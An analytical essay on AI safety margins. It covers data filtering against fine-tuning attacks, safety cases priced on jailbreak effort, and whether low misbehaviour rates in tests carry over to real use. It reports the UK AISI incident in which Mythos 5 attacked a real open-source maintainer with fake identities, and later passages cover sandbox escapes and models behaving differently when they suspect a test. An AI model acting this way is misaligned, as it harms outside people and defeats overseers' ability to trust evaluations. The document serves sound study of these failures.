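These safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer then has no account to ban and cannot take the model back. Users can leave out the classifiers and train the model further to remove its refusals, which leaves only the limits of the model's abilities as protection.

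One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, training several models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training data. In the other version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

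They then tried to put the knowledge back through further training, and measured resistance by the number of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That is a large improvement, but the attack still takes little computing. The original training used 550 billion tokens, and the longest attack used about 0.05% as many. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the attack took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one high-end AI chip can do in less than a day. Collecting the right text may be harder than getting the computing power. A larger model would take more computing to retrain, but filtering might not work as well on it. The unfiltered model in this study got only about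 half the questions right on a four-choice test of the relevant biology, where guessing gives 25%.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with dangerous information in the prompt.

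In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot used a similar idea on a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyberattack material left in. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

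The cuts therefore reversed about a sixth of the gain in hacking ability between the two models. Attackers can pick their targets and try several flaws, so the difference between 81% and 90.5% would hardly matter to them. They could also use DeepSeek's rival model, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

Moonshot may have filtered too late. The model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology, because finding and fixing a software flaw takes largely the same skills as exploiting it. Either way, a score on a fixed test doesn't show how much further training it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot would need to measure that, as O'Brien and colleagues did, before it could claim a margin against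 someone who modifies the model.

### Building a safety case on attacker effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues sketch one for a model that its developer hosts. Skilled testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. A separate team estimates how much time banning users would add. The EU's code requires a margin for circumvention but doesn't give a number, and these measurements could be used to set one.

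The next step is to ask how many attackers would give up. Suppose that an attacker who needs r answers can make Q requests a day when there are no safeguards, and that getting around the safeguards takes E(r) extra days in total. Clymer and colleagues assume that

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

where p_with and p_without are the probabilities that an attempt succeeds within a given time, with and without safeguards. In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer.

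If a novice needs 100 answers and gets five a day, the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading safeguards adds 40 days, the total is 60. If the share of novices willing to continue for t days is e^(−t/30), about 51% would last 20 days but only 14% would last 60, so the safeguards would stop nearly three-quarters of those who would otherwise have finished. Nobody has good data on how long would-be terrorists would keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues warn that their model's inputs are highly uncertain.

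The calculation also assumes that every attacker has to search for a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak takes a lot of effort to find but very little to copy, whereas breaking one encryption key does not help reveal the next. If someone posts such a jailbreak online, the 40 extra days almost disappear for everybody, and the share who finish goes back towards 51%.

Attacker effort is therefore a sound basis for a safety case only if the developer can respond quickly. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because a novice needs a long time to make a weapon even with help. The developer in their example promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, which gives a factor of safety of 3. That month starts only when the developer learns of the jailbreak,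 so an attacker who keeps one secret can use up the margin before the response begins. A month is also too long for harms that take only days, as some cyberattacks might. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

The testers must also be at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues require testers to have more skill than the average novice, equal resources, and a strong financial incentive to succeed. They define a novice as someone with little experience and less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI's lower estimate for the best-defended models is $14,000, which is within that budget, so those models may be within a novice's reach.

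Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI safety cases focus too much on the decision to deploy. In aviation, a safety case covers a system from the start of development until its retirement. Engineers trust an aircraft because of the decisions they made throughout its design, as well as its test results. Feakins et al. also note that safety cases and security cases have traditionally been separate fields, so experience with accidents may not transfer easily to attacks.

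Clymer and colleagues partly meet the objection, because the developer they describe keeps testing while the model is in use. But their case barely covers how the developer trained the model. Filtering the training data would strengthen it, since an attacker who gets past the classifiers with a jailbreak still cannot directly retrieve knowledge the model never learned. Filtering would work like an alternate load path, though a weaker one if the attacker can supply the missing information.

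The effort required of attackers also has to stay high as their tools improve. A longer encryption key steeply increases the attacker's work with little extra work for the defender, but nobody has shown that classifiers work this way. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the single classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair and roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, an estimate based on only two discoveries. Their final system used less computing and was apparently more secure, which shows that better design can help the defender more than extra computing. But developers cannot count on finding another such improvement when they need one.

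AI is likely to make attacks cheaper. If the cost of an automated search fell sixfold a year, in line with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, an attack that costs $14,000 today would cost $58 in about three years. Defenders can use better AI too, so the price may not fall that far. But a developer that measured attacker effort only once, before release, would not know how far it had fallen.

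## Claude Mythos: does a low rate of misbehaviour in tests carry over to use?

An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools and often internet access, can do harm that no user asked for. The load is the model's conduct, and the resistance is the barriers that keep a bad action from causing damage, such as a locked account or a careful reviewer. Developers usually describe this load by the share of test runs in which the model misbehaves. If misbehaviour occurs at random, this rate helps predict future misbehaviour much as snow records help predict the load on a roof. The rate is a less reliable guide if the model acts differently in tests than in use, or if it searches for weak barriers.

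### What 3,000 clean runs prove

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. A developer who sees no misbehaviour in 3,000 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The usual shortcut for this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

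A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million runs. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need three million runs without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are run under the same conditions as use. Suppose one real task in 100 contains an obstacle that the tests never include, and the model misbehaves in 60% of those tasks and in no others. All 3,000 test runs will be clean, but the true rate in use will be 0.6%, six times the supposed limit. Running more tests of the same kind would lower the limit further and make it more misleading.

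### The July 2026 test

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, meaning the one that most reliably acted as intended. Anthropic also said the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. A later model, Mythos 5, took such actions on the open internet.

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks. Each agent had to break into a network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

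In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm from any of the runs, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%, and even that assumes the runs were independent. They were not, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

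The conditions were also unusual. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Some instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route. But the mistake doesn't explain all the unsanctioned actions, since UK AISI also saw them in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

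### Replaying the attack

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run with simulated tools and no internet access. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers restarted the model from such a summary, just before it submitted the malicious code, and varied what the summary contained. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, and separately asked the model about its situation.

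Once it was given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

Several other models also continued attacks that they described as harmful when asked. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear gaps in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, asking a model whether an action is wrong is evidently a poor guide to what it will do halfway through a difficult task.

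Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that it gave for this claim. In 90% of its answers, the model cited as evidence a file that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment, although the year was correct. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that would let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, though they describe their evidence for the cause as relatively indirect.

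### One hundred other scenarios

To test whether the July run was an anomaly, the same researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model then delivered malicious code to a target outside the task.

| Model | Runs | Delivered malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
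| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its zero partly reflects what it could do. It attacked frequently in the replays of the July run, which began with the attack already under way. OpenAI's next two models in the table, which were more capable, had rates of 7% and 32%. A developer who had attributed GPT-5.5's zero to its character would have been wrong about how it behaved in the replays and would have had a poor basis for predicting how its successors would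 behave.

Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays either, which makes its zero more convincing. By the shortcut, 300 clean runs put its rate below 1%. But the runs were 100 scenarios run three times each. If repeats of a scenario always turn out alike, there are only 100 independent trials and the limit is 3%. Both limits apply only to scenarios like these.

Other tests of the same models give very different figures. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic's own simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of Mythos 5.1, a hundred times the 0.3% in the table. The figures don't contradict each other, because Anthropic and UK AISI did not count the same actions, but they show that a rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

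A rate of misbehaviour can look small because it includes many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, that found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, or about one in 120 million. But few of those transcripts can have offered the opportunity for such access. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three of the four incidents, a rate of one in 47,000, which is about 2,500 times as high.

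### Fewer bad actions and more suspicion of tests

Anthropic's newer models do better in these tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes results Anthropic reported in November 2026 from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

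The next month, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. If the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, it will behave worse in use than in tests.

Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. The measured rate is then

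t = a × r_s + (1 − a) × r_u

where r_s is the rate of misbehaviour when the model suspects a test and r_u the rate when it doesn't. With t = 3.1% and a = 96%, r_u could be anything from zero to 78%. The upper figure would apply if all the misbehaviour came from the 4% of runs without suspicion.

Awareness of being tested could even account for the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, in 39% of those runs, but never misbehaved when it suspected a test, its measured rate would be only 1.6%, because it suspects nothing in just 4% of runs. That is lower than the 3.1% Anthropic found.

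This is an upper limit on what awareness of being tested could explain, and it probably overstates the effect. The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests. A model can also consider that it is in a test, dismiss the idea, and act as it would have anyway. The figures are compatible with either a real improvement of more than tenfold or no improvement at all.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which suspected an alignment evaluation generally did not attack. From reading the transcripts, they think suspicion may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models in the replays. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, so suspicion can hardly have lowered its rate of 60%. The newer Claude models mentioned it much more often. XenoSpectrum reports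 that Anthropic suggested better training as part of the reason for their lower rates, while UK AISI could not rule out awareness of the test as a cause.

One way to separate the two explanations is to count only the runs in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested. If it suspects a test in 96% of 3,000 runs, only 120 remain, and 120 runs without misbehaviour would show only that the rate is below about 2.5%. This method also depends on the model writing down its suspicions. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment evaluation, although the question may have prompted some of them.

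Models can also suspect that their surroundings are fake without suspecting a test of their conduct. A test could then show more misbehaviour than real use would, because a model might attack a target it thinks is imaginary. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret. But in July, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that he was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model states that nothing is real.

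UK AISI considers this kind of testing a significantly harder scientific problem than testing abilities, because it has to establish what a model will do when it has the chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in cyber tests. Anthropic kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2, and said that the model's suspicion of tests made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

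Outside review has so far added little to the evidence behind such ratings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's August argument using only the risk report. By September, Anthropic had signed a separate agreement that gives METR much wider access to investigate the incidents.

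### Training on the test

A test can lose its value even if the model never recognises it as a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. The training had not changed the model's conduct much outside those cases.

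Other kinds of training carried over better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. So a fall in the measured rate is better evidence that a model will misbehave less in use if the developer trained it on something unlike the test, and better still if audits not used in training show the same fall.

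Choosing among models by their test scores has a similar effect. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true misbehaviour rate of 1%, and gives each 300 test runs. Any one version has about a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record is 63%. If the developer releases that version and reports its 300 clean runs, the usual calculation suggests a rate below 1%, although the version is no better than the others. Running new tests on the chosen version would correct this.

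### Does strong optimisation amount to an adversary?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about risks from advanced AI since the early 2000s, distinguishes two approaches to security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Someone with ordinary paranoia thinks of possible attacks and blocks each one, while someone with a security mindset looks for a design whose safety rests on as few assumptions as possible. For example, an administrator with ordinary paranoia guards the file of users' passwords, while one with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions, so that a thief who gets the file still doesn't have the passwords. Yudkowsky holds that designers need a security mindset for any system that optimises strongly, because a powerful search for ways to reach a goal will find the cases they overlooked, even without any intent to harm.

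Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, disputes the analogy with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that computer security is hard because intelligent opponents look for flaws, whereas an AI model in training would become such an opponent only if the training had already gone wrong. On this view, engineers should expect ordinary methods of training and testing to work about as well as they do elsewhere in machine learning.

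The July test supports Yudkowsky on barriers. Mythos 5 tried the permitted route first, and when that failed it looked for others. Suppose an environment has 200 forbidden routes and each has a 1% chance of being open. An agent that stumbles into one at random gets through 1% of the time, while an agent that tries them all gets through 87% of the time. The second agent benefits from the weakest barrier just as an attacker does, even though it is only pursuing the task. Mythos 5's stated reasons for stopping support him too, since it mostly held back when the route was impractical.

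Pope's side can point out that the added section telling Mythos 5 not to attack reduced its attacks from 25 replays in 25 to 3, whereas a determined adversary would have ignored the instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues also think that the bias in its reasoning served only the assigned task. Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable of hacking as Mythos 5, by Anthropic's tests, yet it delivered malicious code in 0.3% of the simulated runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. If strong optimisation always led to such attacks, the rate should not have fallen. This last point is weaker the more of the fall came from the model's awareness of the test.

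Neither position settles whether a low rate in tests will carry over to use. Pope may well be right that these models are not adversaries, but they could still behave differently in tests and in use if training made them more careful in situations that look like tests. *Teaching Claude Why* offers some support to both sides, because training on the test itself failed to carry over and training on broader material did better.

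The evidence favours designing the barriers around an agent as if to stop an attacker. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in its cyber tests, and is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. It has concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". An agent with no route to outside systems cannot attack them, whether it would try in 0.3% of runs or in 60%.
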